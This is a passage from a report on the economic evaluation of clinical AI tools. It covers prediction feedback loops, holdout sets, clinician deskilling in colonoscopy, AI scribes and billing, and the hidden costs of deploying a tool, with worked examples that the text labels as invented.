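The second result is that using one model can distort the data used to train another, which Vaid describes in Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* as "a model-eat-model world". Kidney injury can lead to death, so a hospital that prevents the injury also prevents some deaths. A mortality model trained afterwards then learns from patients who had warning signs but survived. When both models run together, acting on one model's prediction can make the other's out of date.

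These losses are simulated, and their size depends on how often clinicians act and how well the treatment works. If the example tool had a specificity of 90%, even the low-end relative loss of 9% would reduce it to about 82% and add roughly 730 false alarms a year. At $2,256 each, the figure from the lung cancer study, these would cost about $1.6m, compared with the tool's net benefit of $0.6m in its best year.

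The team recommended that developers simulate their updating plan at every site, and that hospitals record which patients' care was influenced by a prediction, information that most remedies depend on.

### Detecting the loop

Researchers have since worked on distinguishing a model that has declined from one that only looks worse. In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) estimate how many bad outcomes the model's alerts have prevented by multiplying the increase in treatment since launch by the effect of the treatment. They then add the prevented outcomes back to those observed.

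In the invented sepsis example, suppose that nobody received early treatment before the alert was introduced and that all 100 flagged patients do now. The treatment lowers their risk of shock by 20 percentage points, preventing 20 shocks. The records show 20 shocks among the flagged patients and 10 among the others. Adding back the 20 prevented shocks gives the true figures, with 40 of the 100 warnings correct and a sensitivity of 40 out of 50. The patients without an alert need no correction if the model affects care only through its alerts.

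In the team's own simulations, raising the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points made sensitivity look about 40% lower than it was and the share of warnings that were correct about 65% lower. A true sensitivity of 80% would look like about 48%. The corrected estimates stayed close to the truth, even when clinicians also began to use another new test that prompted the same treatment. The method's weak point is that the hospital has to know the treatment effect. Estimating it from records requires data on everything that influenced both the decision to treat and the outcome, and no test can confirm that nothing is missing. The method also handles only yes-or-no outcomes and a single prediction per patient.

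Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, ask whether predictions affect outcomes at all. Their test assigns predictions at random and checks whether the "high risk" and "low risk" groups end up with different outcomes. If the rates of the bad outcome are *a* and *b*, the number of patients needed in each group is about

*N* = 3.84 × [2(*a* + *b*) − (*a* + *b*)²] / [2(*a* − *b*)²]

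For rates of 10% and 5% that is about 210 patients per group, for 10% and 8% about 1,570, and for 10% and 9% about 6,600. At these sizes the expected difference only just reaches statistical significance, so the test would miss a real effect of that size about half the time. Detecting it four times in five would take roughly twice as many patients. When the two rates were almost equal, even 10,000 patients per group were too few. A small loop can therefore go undetected in a single hospital for years. The bigger obstacle is ethical, because a random forecast may lead a doctor to think that a very sick patient is safe. Gower-Winter and Krempl suggest running the test before launch, while a developer is still collecting data, but the ethical objection would remain.

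### Holdout sets and what they cost

A holdout set is a group of patients who get usual care, including any treatment their doctor thinks they need, but no score from the model. Their data therefore show risk unaffected by the model, and the team that updates the model trains it only on these patients. Patients who received a score but no treatment cannot replace them, because a doctor saw the score and decided not to treat them, so they differ from the rest.

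The price is that the held-out patients lose the benefit of the model. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues write the total cost as

ℓ(*n*) = *k*₁*n* + *k*₂(*n*)(*N* − *n*)

Here *N* is the number of patients in one update cycle and *n* the number held out. A patient without a score costs *k*₁ on average, and a patient whose score comes from a model trained on *n* people costs *k*₂(*n*). A larger holdout set raises the total cost of patients without a score, but it also improves the next model, which lowers *k*₂ for everyone else. Because each additional training patient improves the model less, the total cost is lowest at some intermediate holdout size.

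They also show how the cost grows with the size of the programme. Suppose a programme sees *N* patients a year, updates its model *m* times a year and holds out *n* patients each time. Leaving out constants,

Yearly cost ≈ *nm* + *N*/*n* + *N*/*m*

The first term comes from the patients without a score, the second from the prediction error of training on only *n* people, which affects everybody, and the third from the drift that builds up between updates. If *n* and *m* both equal the cube root of *N*, all three terms equal *N* to the power 2/3, and any other choice of powers makes at least one of them grow faster. A programme with 1,000 times as many patients then has 100 times the total cost, or a tenth of the cost per patient. With naive updating or no updating, the error never disappears, so the cost grows at least in proportion to *N*.

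The result is of limited use for budgeting because it counts bad outcomes but not the price of an update. It also requires a programme with 1,000 times as many patients to update ten times as often, which few would do if each update needed a $300,000 validation. On a fixed schedule, drift makes the harm grow in proportion to *N* under any strategy. Even then, the holdout set does about as well as a hypothetical programme that could observe untreated risk without withholding anything, and the best *n* grows only with the square root of *N*.

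Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues use the example of a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. Doctors give aspirin to the 10% of women with the highest predicted risk. A region of 5 million people with 80,000 pregnancies a year has 400,000 pregnancies (*N*) between updates if the score is updated every five years. The best holdout set has about 10,271 women, or 2.6%, and the region would expect 8,172 cases over the five years. A second method, which assumes less about how the model improves with data, gives 13,313 women and 8,164 cases. That set is about 3,000 women larger, but the expected total differs by only eight cases, so the exact size hardly matters. They advise erring on the large side, because cases rise faster when the set is too small than when it is too large.

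A rough calculation from their figures suggests 15 to 35 extra cases of pre-eclampsia among the held-out women. The team had no access to the original patient data, so they used synthetic data to estimate how fast the score improves. They also seem to multiply the risk of treated women by 0.37, the proportion by which aspirin reduces it, when they should multiply by 0.63, the proportion that remains. That would overstate the value of the score, but it probably doesn't change the best size for the held-out group much, because the same factor scales both the harm to the held-out women and the gain to the rest.

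### The ethical dispute

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that refusing a holdout set can be the less ethical choice, since it spares a few thousand patients from going without a score but gives everyone a worse one. They make an exception where it is unacceptable for even one patient to go without a score, in which case *k*₁ is in effect infinite and the hospital has to accept a worse model. They consider holdout sets least problematic for conditions such as tooth decay, where usual care is often good enough.

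*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) shares two authors with that paper and also favours holdout sets, but it explains the conflict more fully. A doctor who has a good risk score ought to use it for the patient being treated, while a regulator responsible for all patients ought to keep the score accurate. Who is disadvantaged depends on how the hospital picks the patients who go without a score. A random sample gives the best data, but the patients in it haven't agreed to go without one. Holding out whole hospitals or districts spares doctors from treating neighbouring patients differently, but it makes care depend on where patients live. Volunteers have consented, but they tend to differ from other patients, so the updated model may work less well for groups that don't volunteer.

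Ansari and colleagues object that once clinicians rely on a tool, it has become the standard of care, and withholding it to create a holdout set may put patients at risk. Their method lets a hospital estimate the untreated risk without withholding the tool, provided the hospital knows how well the treatment works and records who received it. Chislett and colleagues reply in effect that most UK hospitals lack the digital systems to record how a score influenced a decision, and that doctors often could not say. Ansari's method looks like the better choice for a single drug with good trial evidence, but a holdout set is easier to defend for something as diffuse as the decision to operate.

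Balcarcel and colleagues also list prediction under intervention, which estimates a patient's risk under each possible treatment. A sepsis model, for example, would estimate the risk with early fluids and the risk without them. This removes the cause of the feedback loop, but it ideally needs data from randomised trials. With ordinary records, it relies on the same untestable assumption as Ansari's method.

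### What the loops do to an economic evaluation

An analyst who uses accuracy figures collected after launch will undervalue a tool that prevents what it predicts. For the invented sepsis alert, the analyst would enter a sensitivity of 67% instead of 80% and might advise the hospital to drop an alert that prevents 20 shocks per 1,000 patients. Or the hospital might pay for unnecessary retraining that makes the model worse. Tools that find existing disease are less affected by this problem, because treating a cancer does not remove the diagnosis from the records. Feedback affects these tools through testing instead. If specialists examine only the people the tool flags, the cases it misses are recorded as healthy, and the tool looks more accurate than it is.

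When a forecast is self-fulfilling, the error makes the tool look better than it is. In the ECMO case, withholding treatment saves money. When the model predicts 9% survival, an analyst would still count nine lives lost by refusing treatment to 100 patients. After retraining, the model predicts 0%, so the same policy appears to cause no deaths and ECMO for these patients appears to be a waste of money. The evaluation would then support the policy that produced the data.

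Analysts can avoid measuring accuracy and instead compare patients' outcomes before and after the launch. This counts prevented shocks as a benefit, but it also includes the effects of anything else that changed at the time. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* also describes the problem of regression to the mean. Hospitals often buy a tool after an unusually bad year, and the next year would probably have been better anyway. Comparing observed outcomes with the model's forecasts is also unreliable. At Vanderbilt, Davis and colleagues followed a model that predicts hospital readmission. In the last year of their study, actual readmissions seemed to be falling relative to predicted ones, and they note that this could mean either better care or worse calibration. An analyst would value better care as a health gain but treat worse calibration as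 a fault.

A before-and-after comparison is also misleading when another model was already in use during the "before" period. If a hospital introduces a mortality model after the sepsis alert, the alert has already prevented some of the deaths, and the new model will seem to add little. No standard evaluation of a tool counts the accuracy that later models lose because the tool has damaged their data, although the 2023 simulation suggests that this loss can be large.

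Comparing patients just above and just below the cut-off solves part of the problem. Their risk is almost the same, but only those above the cut-off trigger the alert, so a jump in outcomes there shows the effect of acting on the alert. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) extends this method to models that change while in use, and its simulations gave stable results with 3,000 patients. The method measures the benefit only for patients near the cut-off, but an economic model also needs the benefit for those at much higher risk.

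### The example tool with a holdout set

With two retrainings at $300,000 each, the example tool finds 460 extra cases over five years and has a net benefit of $2.0m. Suppose the clinic holds out 5% of its patients, or 500 a year, and pays no licence fee for them. The clinic then finds 23 fewer extra cases, worth $230,000, and saves $100,000 in licence fees, so the net benefit falls by $130,000 to $1.87m. If the vendor charges the full fee anyway, the net benefit falls to $1.77m.

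| Policy | Net benefit over five years |
| --- | --- |
| Two retrainings, clean data at no cost | $2.0m |
| Two retrainings, 5% of patients held out | $1.87m |
| Two retrainings on affected records, new models start at 78% sensitivity | $1.4m |
| No retraining | $1.0m |

The third row assumes that the feedback loop lowers each new model's sensitivity by two percentage points. The holdout set costs $130,000 and has to lead to 13 more cases found to pay for itself. The retrained models serve the other 95% of patients for three years, and 2,850 of those patients are ill during that time. Clean data therefore only need to raise the models' sensitivity by about half a percentage point.

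The 5% is illustrative and probably too small for this clinic. By the first retraining, at the end of the second year, the holdout set would contain 1,000 people, of whom about 100 are ill, too few to train most diagnostic models. Ten such clinics could pool their data to get about 1,000 ill patients at the same cost to each. The clinic could also stop holding people out after the fourth year, since no retraining within the five years uses data from the fifth, which would bring the net benefit back up to $1.90m.

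## How clinicians and demand respond

Clinicians change as they work with a tool, and so does the amount of care patients receive afterwards, but a static evaluation holds both constant.

Much of the evidence on how clinicians adapt comes from colonoscopy, a camera examination of the large bowel. AI software marks possible polyps on the screen while the doctor looks. Doctors are judged by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

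### Learning to use the tool, and learning to ignore it

The US Veterans Health Administration gave the software to 42 randomly chosen facilities and compared them with 97 others. According to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, the adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at facilities with the AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others. The gain did not depend on a doctor's years of experience.

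In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies performed before, during and after their use of AI. The seven inexperienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of examinations without AI and 39.5% with it. The six experienced doctors went from 28.3% to 26.7%, a change within the margin of error. An evaluation that applied the inexperienced doctors' gain to a whole hospital would overstate the tool's value.

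The researchers had expected the improvement to last, but after they removed the AI, the trainees did no better than at the start once the analysis allowed for differences between patients. Three of the seven trainees did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that last phase, so the study could have missed a modest gain. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better, but they studied only six people. If such learning is real, a static evaluation undervalues the tool.

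Clinicians can also stop paying attention to alerts. Of 124 doctors who answered the veterans' survey, half thought the AI gave too many false alerts, although about three-quarters used it in more than 80% of screening and surveillance examinations. Some of the Norwegian doctors found its sound signal disturbing. If clinicians at the clinic with the example tool ignored 30% of the correct alerts for cases that usual care would have missed, the tool would find 70 extra cases a year instead of 100, and its five-year net benefit would fall from $3.0m to $1.5m.

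Over-reliance is the opposite failure. If clinicians accept whatever the tool shows, nobody catches the cases it misses, and patients bear the full harm when its performance drifts.

### Colonoscopies without AI in Poland

The best-known evidence that clinicians lose skill comes from four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. They were part of a trial in which the date determined whether the software was on or off. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

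| Colonoscopies | Number | Share with an adenoma |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the centres had AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. The estimated effect of AI also depends on the comparison, as the third row shows. Detection with AI was 2.9 points higher than in unaided examinations during the same months, but 3.1 points lower than before anyone had AI, though the latter difference could be chance.

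The study was observational, and Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme at the same time, in January 2022. This freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and they did 1,382 examinations in the second period, against 795 in the first. The new patients may have differed in ways the records didn't capture, and the team had no data on how long doctors spent looking. Detection rates fell furthest at the centres where they had been highest, as would happen if the earlier rates had been partly luck. Most of the fall came from five female doctors, whose combined rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 male doctors dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

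van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, proposed a milder reading. Doctors who can rely on a tool for one part of a task practise that part less and give more attention to others, which is harmful only if the hospital lets the skills it still needs decay. They recommend that hospitals audit performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular work with the AI off. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses.

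Two later studies found no such decline. The experienced Norwegian doctors had a detection rate of 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after they stopped using it, which was not a significant change. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI on other days, and that the effect fades once the AI is gone. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) doesn't fit well with that explanation. It followed 4,712 matched patients at a Japanese hospital with AI in half of its endoscopy rooms, and detection in the rooms without AI did not decline over three years. The study covered only one hospital and left out novices, but its conditions were closer to the Polish ones. The Polish result may therefore be due more to the upheaval of early 2022 than to AI. There is little evidence outside colonoscopy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical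 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence on skill retention only in the Polish study.

Even a small loss of skill could change an evaluation, because clinicians would find fewer cases when the tool is retired or breaks down. In the drift example, the clinic gained $0.2m by retiring the tool before its fifth year, when the tool found 72% of cases and unaided clinicians found 70%. If years with the tool had reduced unaided sensitivity to 68%, the clinic would have gained nothing by retiring it. A month-long breakdown costs $83,000 if clinicians still find 70% of cases, but about $208,000 if their detection has dropped by a fifth, as in Poland, to about 55%.

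A bigger worry is that clinicians' unaided performance, the comparator, may have fallen since the tool arrived. Suppose the example tool's ten-point advantage came from a trial in which the same clinicians found 80% of cases with it and 70% without it, but they had found 76% before they started using it. The real gain would then be four points, and the tool would only break even. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the randomised colonoscopy trials have this flaw. The veterans' study largely avoids it, because the comparison facilities had no AI, and it still found a gain of nearly five points.

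### More findings, more care

A more sensitive test sends more people for follow-up. *Frontier artificial intelligence and health technology assessment* (Hill, Pulsford and colleagues, 2026), a report commissioned by NICE, describes how AI can find cases earlier, change referral patterns and lower the threshold for further investigation. Diagnosed patients may then need years of monitoring. Because the costs come before the benefits, an economic model with a short time horizon can undervalue a good tool.

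Overdiagnosis is the detection of disease that would never have caused harm, and some of what a sensitive test finds is of this kind. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* covers 17,604 colonoscopies. Doctors found adenomas in 29.5% of examinations with AI and 27.3% without, but they found advanced adenomas in 5.6% with AI and 5.7% without. The extra findings were mainly tiny growths, few of which are likely to become cancer, but each one can lead to a removal, a laboratory test and an earlier return visit.

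Ekmektzoglou and Rokkas (2026), in *Beyond diagnostic accuracy*, cite an analysis in which AI led doctors to remove harmless tissue 39% more often. The veterans' study found no such increase, so the size of the effect probably varies between hospitals and products. The study also had no data on advanced growths and found no difference in cancers detected. The Veterans Health Administration has nonetheless decided to buy the software for all its facilities, which do about 240,000 colonoscopies a year. If adenoma detection rose by 4.2 percentage points, roughly 10,000 more patients a year would have a recorded adenoma.

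Each extra case that the example tool finds yields $15,000 in health benefits and costs $5,000 to treat, for a net value of $10,000. An overdiagnosed case costs the same to treat but yields no health benefit, so its net value is −$5,000 even if the treatment does no harm.

| Share of extra cases that are overdiagnosed | Value a year | Net benefit over five years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $1.0m | $3.0m |
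| 20% | $0.7m | $1.5m |
| 40% | $0.4m | $0 |

Demand can also rise because the software recommends more care. Xi (2026), in *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs*, summarises a comparison across 200 cases in which the tests and referrals that language models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as those in physicians' plans. Because a doctor could refuse these recommendations, the figure is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

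Extra care helps only if there is capacity to provide it. That limit can be tight, as at the Polish centres, where examinations rose by nearly three-quarters as soon as the screening programme stopped competing for the same rooms. Suppose the hospital that treats the example clinic's patients can take only 60 of the 100 extra cases each year. After five years it has treated 300 and has 200 waiting, more than three years' work at that rate. The net benefit so far is $1.0m instead of $3.0m. The other $2.0m is only delayed if the hospital expands and the waiting patients don't deteriorate, but part of it is lost if their condition worsens. If the new patients displace others from the queue, even the $1.0m is too high.

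### Where a saved minute goes

Many clinical AI tools are marketed as saving time. Clinicians may use that time to see more patients or go home earlier, or it may be absorbed into the working day with no measurable effect. Only seeing more patients readily produces financial or health gains. Shorter hours have value if they keep staff from leaving, but analysts have to show that they do.

AI scribes, which record a consultation and draft the clinical note, provide the best recent evidence. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a randomised trial of two products among 238 doctors. According to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, doctors given one of the products, Nabla, cut their average time per note by 41 seconds, while doctors without a scribe cut theirs by 18. The software therefore saved about 23 seconds per note, but a before-and-after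 comparison with no control group would have put the saving at 41.

Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that a second randomised trial found a larger saving of 0.36 hours (about 22 minutes) a day, and lower exhaustion. UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* gives the same trial's saving as 30 minutes.

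Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* reports on the largest of these studies, which followed more than 1,800 scribe users and 6,770 other clinicians at five American institutions. For every eight scheduled hours, users spent 16 minutes less on documentation but only 13 minutes less in the record system overall, so they spent some of the saved time on other work on the computer. The researchers, quoted in The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds*, suggest this work was checking notes, answering patients' messages and dealing with test results. Work outside scheduled hours did not change significantly. Users saw half an extra patient a week, worth $167 a month in revenue. Only 32% of them used the scribe in more than half of their visits, and those who did saved about three times as much documentation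 time.

This example shows how a claimed time saving shrinks. UChicago Medicine's *Studies suggest ambient AI saves time, reduces burnout and fosters patient connection* quotes a doctor who estimates that saving two or three minutes on each of 20 patients a day adds up to several hours a week. The example uses the lower figure and assumes that a doctor's time costs $2 a minute, a visit takes 20 minutes and the doctor works 46 weeks a year.

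| What the analyst counts | Minutes a week | Value a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The claim: 2 minutes for each of 100 patients | 200 | $18,400 |
| Measured saving: 13 minutes a day | 65 | $5,980 |
| Time that became visits: half a visit a week | 10 | $920 |

About 15% of the measured time saving, and 5% of the claimed one, went to more care. If a licence cost $200 a month (an invented price), the scribe would be a bargain on the first row's figures but lose about $1,500 a year on the last row's. The other 55 minutes don't help cover the licence fee, though they may still make the doctor's week better, which could explain the lower exhaustion.

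The conversion rate also matters for AI tools other than scribes. In Hill and Roadevin's evaluation of British breast screening, nearly all of the gain from AI reading came from lower costs, mainly for staff time. If the hospital keeps the same radiologists on the same salaries and they do nothing more for patients, most of that gain disappears, and the hospital still has to pay for the software. An AI that takes over whole reading sessions is more likely to produce real savings than one that saves scattered minutes, because a manager can reassign a session.

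### When the notes raise the bill

In the United States, where providers bill by the complexity of a visit, AI scribes can increase revenue without saving time. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) compared 698 doctors who adopted a scribe at one Californian health system with 867 who did not. Adopters billed 1.81 more relative value units (the units Medicare uses to set fees) a week, worth $3,044 a year per doctor. They also saw 0.80 more patients a week, and insurers did not reject more of their claims. Doctors chose whether to adopt, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

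Holmgren and colleagues could not tell how much of the increase came from extra care and how much from coding. UCSF reports the 0.80 extra visits as a 2.8% rise, which implies about 29 visits a week. At 0.04 more units per visit, higher billing per visit would account for roughly 1.1 of the 1.81 extra units. The margin of error on the 0.04 is so wide that the true share could be anywhere from a third to all of the increase.

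The Peterson Health Technology Institute found that one health system gained $1,004 a month per provider, about four times the Californian figure (Bruce, 2026, *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs*). The data company Trilliant Health analysed six systems that adopted scribes and found that the share of new-patient visits billed at the two highest levels rose by 12 to 20 percentage points between 2018 and 2024 (HLTH, 2026). Much of that period came before scribes were common, so they can't explain all of the rise.

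LaPointe (2026) reports in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* that insurers blame AI for billing that exceeds the care provided, while the companies that make the billing tools blame the payment system. Both could be partly right, because a fuller note may justify a higher billing code that the doctor used to forget. The GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, considers the overall effect on spending uncertain in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026) and notes that insurers, employers, patients or taxpayers would bear any increase.

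Whether extra billing counts as a gain or a loss in an economic evaluation depends on the perspective taken. If a scribe moves the same visit to a higher code, the hospital gains exactly what the payer loses, and the patient's health is unchanged. A hospital would count the $3,044 as a return on the licence, while a payer would count it as a cost except where it bought extra care. The University of Minnesota School of Public Health is using Medicare claims to separate additional visits from more intensive coding. Until those results are available, an analyst can run the model twice, treating all of the extra billing as care in one run and as coding in the other.

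## Costs that evaluations leave out

So far the example clinic has paid for a licence, two retrainings and a holdout set. A hospital also has to connect a tool to its records, test it on its own patients, train staff, monitor the tool and eventually remove it. Morse, Bagley and Shah used the phrase "hidden deployment cost" in the title of a 2020 *Nature Medicine* article. Morse and Shah later worked on a review process at Stanford Health Care, described in *Standing on FURM ground* (Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues, 2024). FURM stands for fair, useful and reliable models. Each review includes a financial projection for the first five years after launch.

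### From licence to removal

| Cost | What it pays for | When it falls | What makes it grow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purchase or licence | The right to use the software | At the start, yearly or with each use | Patients or users, depending on the contract |
| Hardware | Servers, storage and power | At the start, and again every few years | Use, in steps, as capacity runs out |
| Integration | Connections to patient records and imaging systems | At the start, and again when either system changes | Systems connected |
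| Local validation | Tests on the hospital's own patients | Before launch and after each update | Versions of the tool |
| Training | Staff time spent learning the tool | Before launch, and as new staff arrive | Users |
| Monitoring | Checks on accuracy, missing data and alerts | Throughout use | Tools |
| Security | Reviews, access checks and repairs | Before launch, then throughout use | Tools and users |
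| Governance | Committees that approve and review tools | Before launch, then at intervals | Tools |
| Liability | Insurance, legal advice and claims | Yearly, or years after a mistake | Patients |
| Removal | Disconnection, archiving and a replacement | At the end | Systems connected |

Licence fees and liability often rise with the number of patients. Most of the rest are fixed costs, which are about the same whether the tool reads 1,000 scans a year or 50,000. (They are fixed only within limits. A hospital that doubles its number of users may need another server or another support worker.)

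The staff who act on a tool's output can cost more than any item in the table. One proposal at Stanford would have used AI to find cancer patients likely to need emergency care, so that nurses could contact them beforehand. Callahan and colleagues expected it to reach about 700 patients a year and judged it unsustainable because it required full-time nurses.

### One-off costs and net present value

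Suppose the example clinic spends $500,000 before launch on integration, including local validation, a security review and training, and then $100,000 a year on monitoring and governance. Both figures are invented. Over five years these costs total $1.0m and reduce the net benefit from $1.87m to $0.87m, which is 29% of the original $3.0m. The total excludes the costs of liability and removal.

The $500,000 is a capital cost, which means that the clinic pays it once for something that lasts several years. A one-year evaluation that included all of it would add $50 to the cost of each patient. To avoid this, analysts convert a capital cost *K* into equal yearly payments with the same present value, at a discount rate *r* over a useful life of *n* years:

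Yearly cost = *K* × *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*)

Spread over five years at 3.5%, $500,000 becomes about $110,700 a year, or $11 per patient. Over ten years it would be $60,100 a year, and over three years $178,500. The useful life is a guess, because a better product may replace this one in three years. If the clinic can reuse the connection for the replacement, that part of the cost should be spread over more years than the rest.

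Net present value (NPV) handles the same problem by leaving each payment in the year when it falls and discounting it:

NPV = sum over all years *t* of (benefits − costs in year *t*) / (1 + *r*)^*t*

The table applies this to the example tool, with costs in thousands of dollars. The clinic pays for integration before launch (year 0) and for retraining at the end of the second and fourth years.

| End of year | Value of cases found, less licence and monitoring | Integration and retraining | Net | Present value | Running total |
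| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | −500 | −500 | −500 | −500 |
| 1 | 470 | 0 | 470 | 454 | −46 |
| 2 | 280 | −300 | −20 | −19 | −65 |
| 3 | 470 | 0 | 470 | 424 | 359 |
| 4 | 280 | −300 | −20 | −17 | 342 |
| 5 | 470 | 0 | 470 | 396 | 738 |

The NPV is about $0.74m. Discounting takes 15% off the total here but only 10% off the static $3.0m, because the integration cost comes before any of the benefit. The running total also shows that if the vendor withdrew the product after one year, the clinic would be $46,000 worse off than if it had never bought it, a risk that the five-year figure leaves out.

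### Why volume decides the result

In the static evaluation, the example tool is worth $60 per patient in a clinic of any size, because the licence is its only cost and the clinic pays it per patient. Fixed costs change this. If each patient brings a margin *m* after the licence fee, and fixed costs come to *F*, then for *N* patients

Net benefit = *N* × *m* − *F*

and the tool breaks even at *N* = *F*/*m*. With two retrainings and the holdout set, the example tool finds 437 extra cases in five years, worth $4.37m, and costs $1.9m in licences. That leaves $2.47m, or $49.40 for each of the 50,000 patients. Fixed costs are $1.6m, made up of $0.5m for integration, $0.5m for monitoring and governance and $0.6m for retraining. The clinic therefore needs about 32,400 patients over five years, or 6,500 a year, to break even.

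| Patients a year | Fixed cost per patient | Net benefit over five years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 | $64 | −$0.37m |
| 10,000 | $32 | $0.87m |
| 20,000 | $16 | $3.34m |
| 40,000 | $8 | $8.28m |

The tool's accuracy and licence fee are the same in every row. A small clinic could save money by retraining only once, but this lowers the break-even point only to about 6,200 patients a year.

Callahan and colleagues report how six proposals fared at Stanford. They also cite a 2017 article by Sendak, Balu and Schulman, which estimates that integrating a single model into a hospital's workflow costs over $200,000. The last column spreads $200,000 over five years of patients, without interest.

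| Proposed use of AI | Patients a year | Financial projection | Went ahead | Integration per patient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Improving notes and billing codes | 35,000 | Sustains itself | Yes | $1 |
| Measuring calcium in heart arteries from CT scans | 5,800 | Sustains itself | No | $7 |
| Detecting sepsis that starts in hospital | 2,700 | Needs outside money | No | $15 |
| Screening for narrowed leg arteries | 1,400 | Sustains itself | Yes | $29 |
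| Preventing emergency visits by cancer patients | 700 | Needs outside money | No | $57 |
| Spotting severe heart attacks in the emergency department | 150 | Needs outside money | No | $267 |

Stanford turned down the heart attack tool because it would affect too few patients to justify the cost. The sepsis tool would have reached almost twice as many patients as the artery screening, but it still needed outside money. The expected cost of the cases it missed outweighed the benefit of those it caught, so it would have lost money per patient, and reaching more patients would not have made up the loss.

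These projections cover the hospital's own finances and are not an economic evaluation. In the artery screening, a large share of the projected margin came from follow-up tests on patients the model had wrongly flagged. The hospital earns money from those tests, while a payer would count them as a cost with no health gain. Callahan and colleagues acknowledge that payers might object. Stanford was still using its review process in January, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Stanford Health Care Focuses on Fair, Useful, and Reliable AI Models* (2026).

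### What evaluations count

In a 2026 review in *Value in Health*, Godoy Junior and colleagues checked which costs 117 evaluations of medical AI had included. Most of the evaluations reported savings or good value, but only 28% included implementation costs and 57% included operational costs. At least 43% therefore left out the cost of running and maintaining the software.

Other reviews are harder to compare because they use the term "indirect costs" differently. El Arab and Al Moosa found indirect costs in only 4 of 19 studies. In health economics the term usually means lost earnings and similar losses outside the health system, but Ekmektzoglou and Rokkas use it for staff training, software maintenance, cybersecurity, cloud computing, legal liability and regulatory compliance. They say relatively few studies include these costs.

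*Value of AI in Critical Care Using Real-World Evidence* evaluates Korean software that predicts deaths in intensive care, using a single price of 1.2 million won (about $890) per admission. Korean insurance pays no fee for AI monitoring, so the developer estimated the price from existing fees for electronic monitoring on ordinary wards. Those fees total about $54 a day, so the price equals roughly 16 days of ward monitoring. Because the price is one sum, readers can't tell how much of it would cover integration, validation or upkeep. The total also rises in proportion to admissions. A hospital with 100 admissions would pay $89,000 and one with 2,000 would pay $1.78 million, although connecting the software would probably cost both about the same.

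The second evaluation, *Prospective economic evaluation of a predictive artificial intelligence model for sepsis* (Giglio, Macias-Fassio and colleagues, 2026), itemises more of the costs of a warning system at a 450-bed Spanish hospital. It counts €200,000 for installation, including the connection to the hospital's information system, and €100,000 a year for upkeep, monitoring and retraining. Unusually, it therefore includes the cost of the work that might justify its assumption of constant accuracy. It leaves out the cost of the month of system adaptation and staff training before launch, as well as any licence fee or development cost. The team helped to develop the system, but another hospital would probably pay for its development through the price. The evaluation also omits any money the hospital saved by no longer maintaining its previous rule-based warning system, which would count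 in the AI's favour.

The projected net present value was €3.55m over five years. The omitted costs would have to reach about €750,000 a year to cancel it, so a missing training budget would barely change the result. The savings estimate is much weaker. Giglio and colleagues valued shorter stays at the full daily tariff for a bed, which they describe as an upper limit because most hospital costs continue when a bed is empty. Costs had also been falling before the AI was introduced. By their figures, the system covers its listed costs if about 16% of the estimated savings are real. If the true costs were twice the listed costs, that share would be 32%.

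The sensitivity analysis varied each listed cost around its stated value, with a standard error of 20%, in 10,000 simulations. Fewer than 3% of the runs gave a negative result, but the analysis could not test the effect of missing cost categories such as training, which every run left out.

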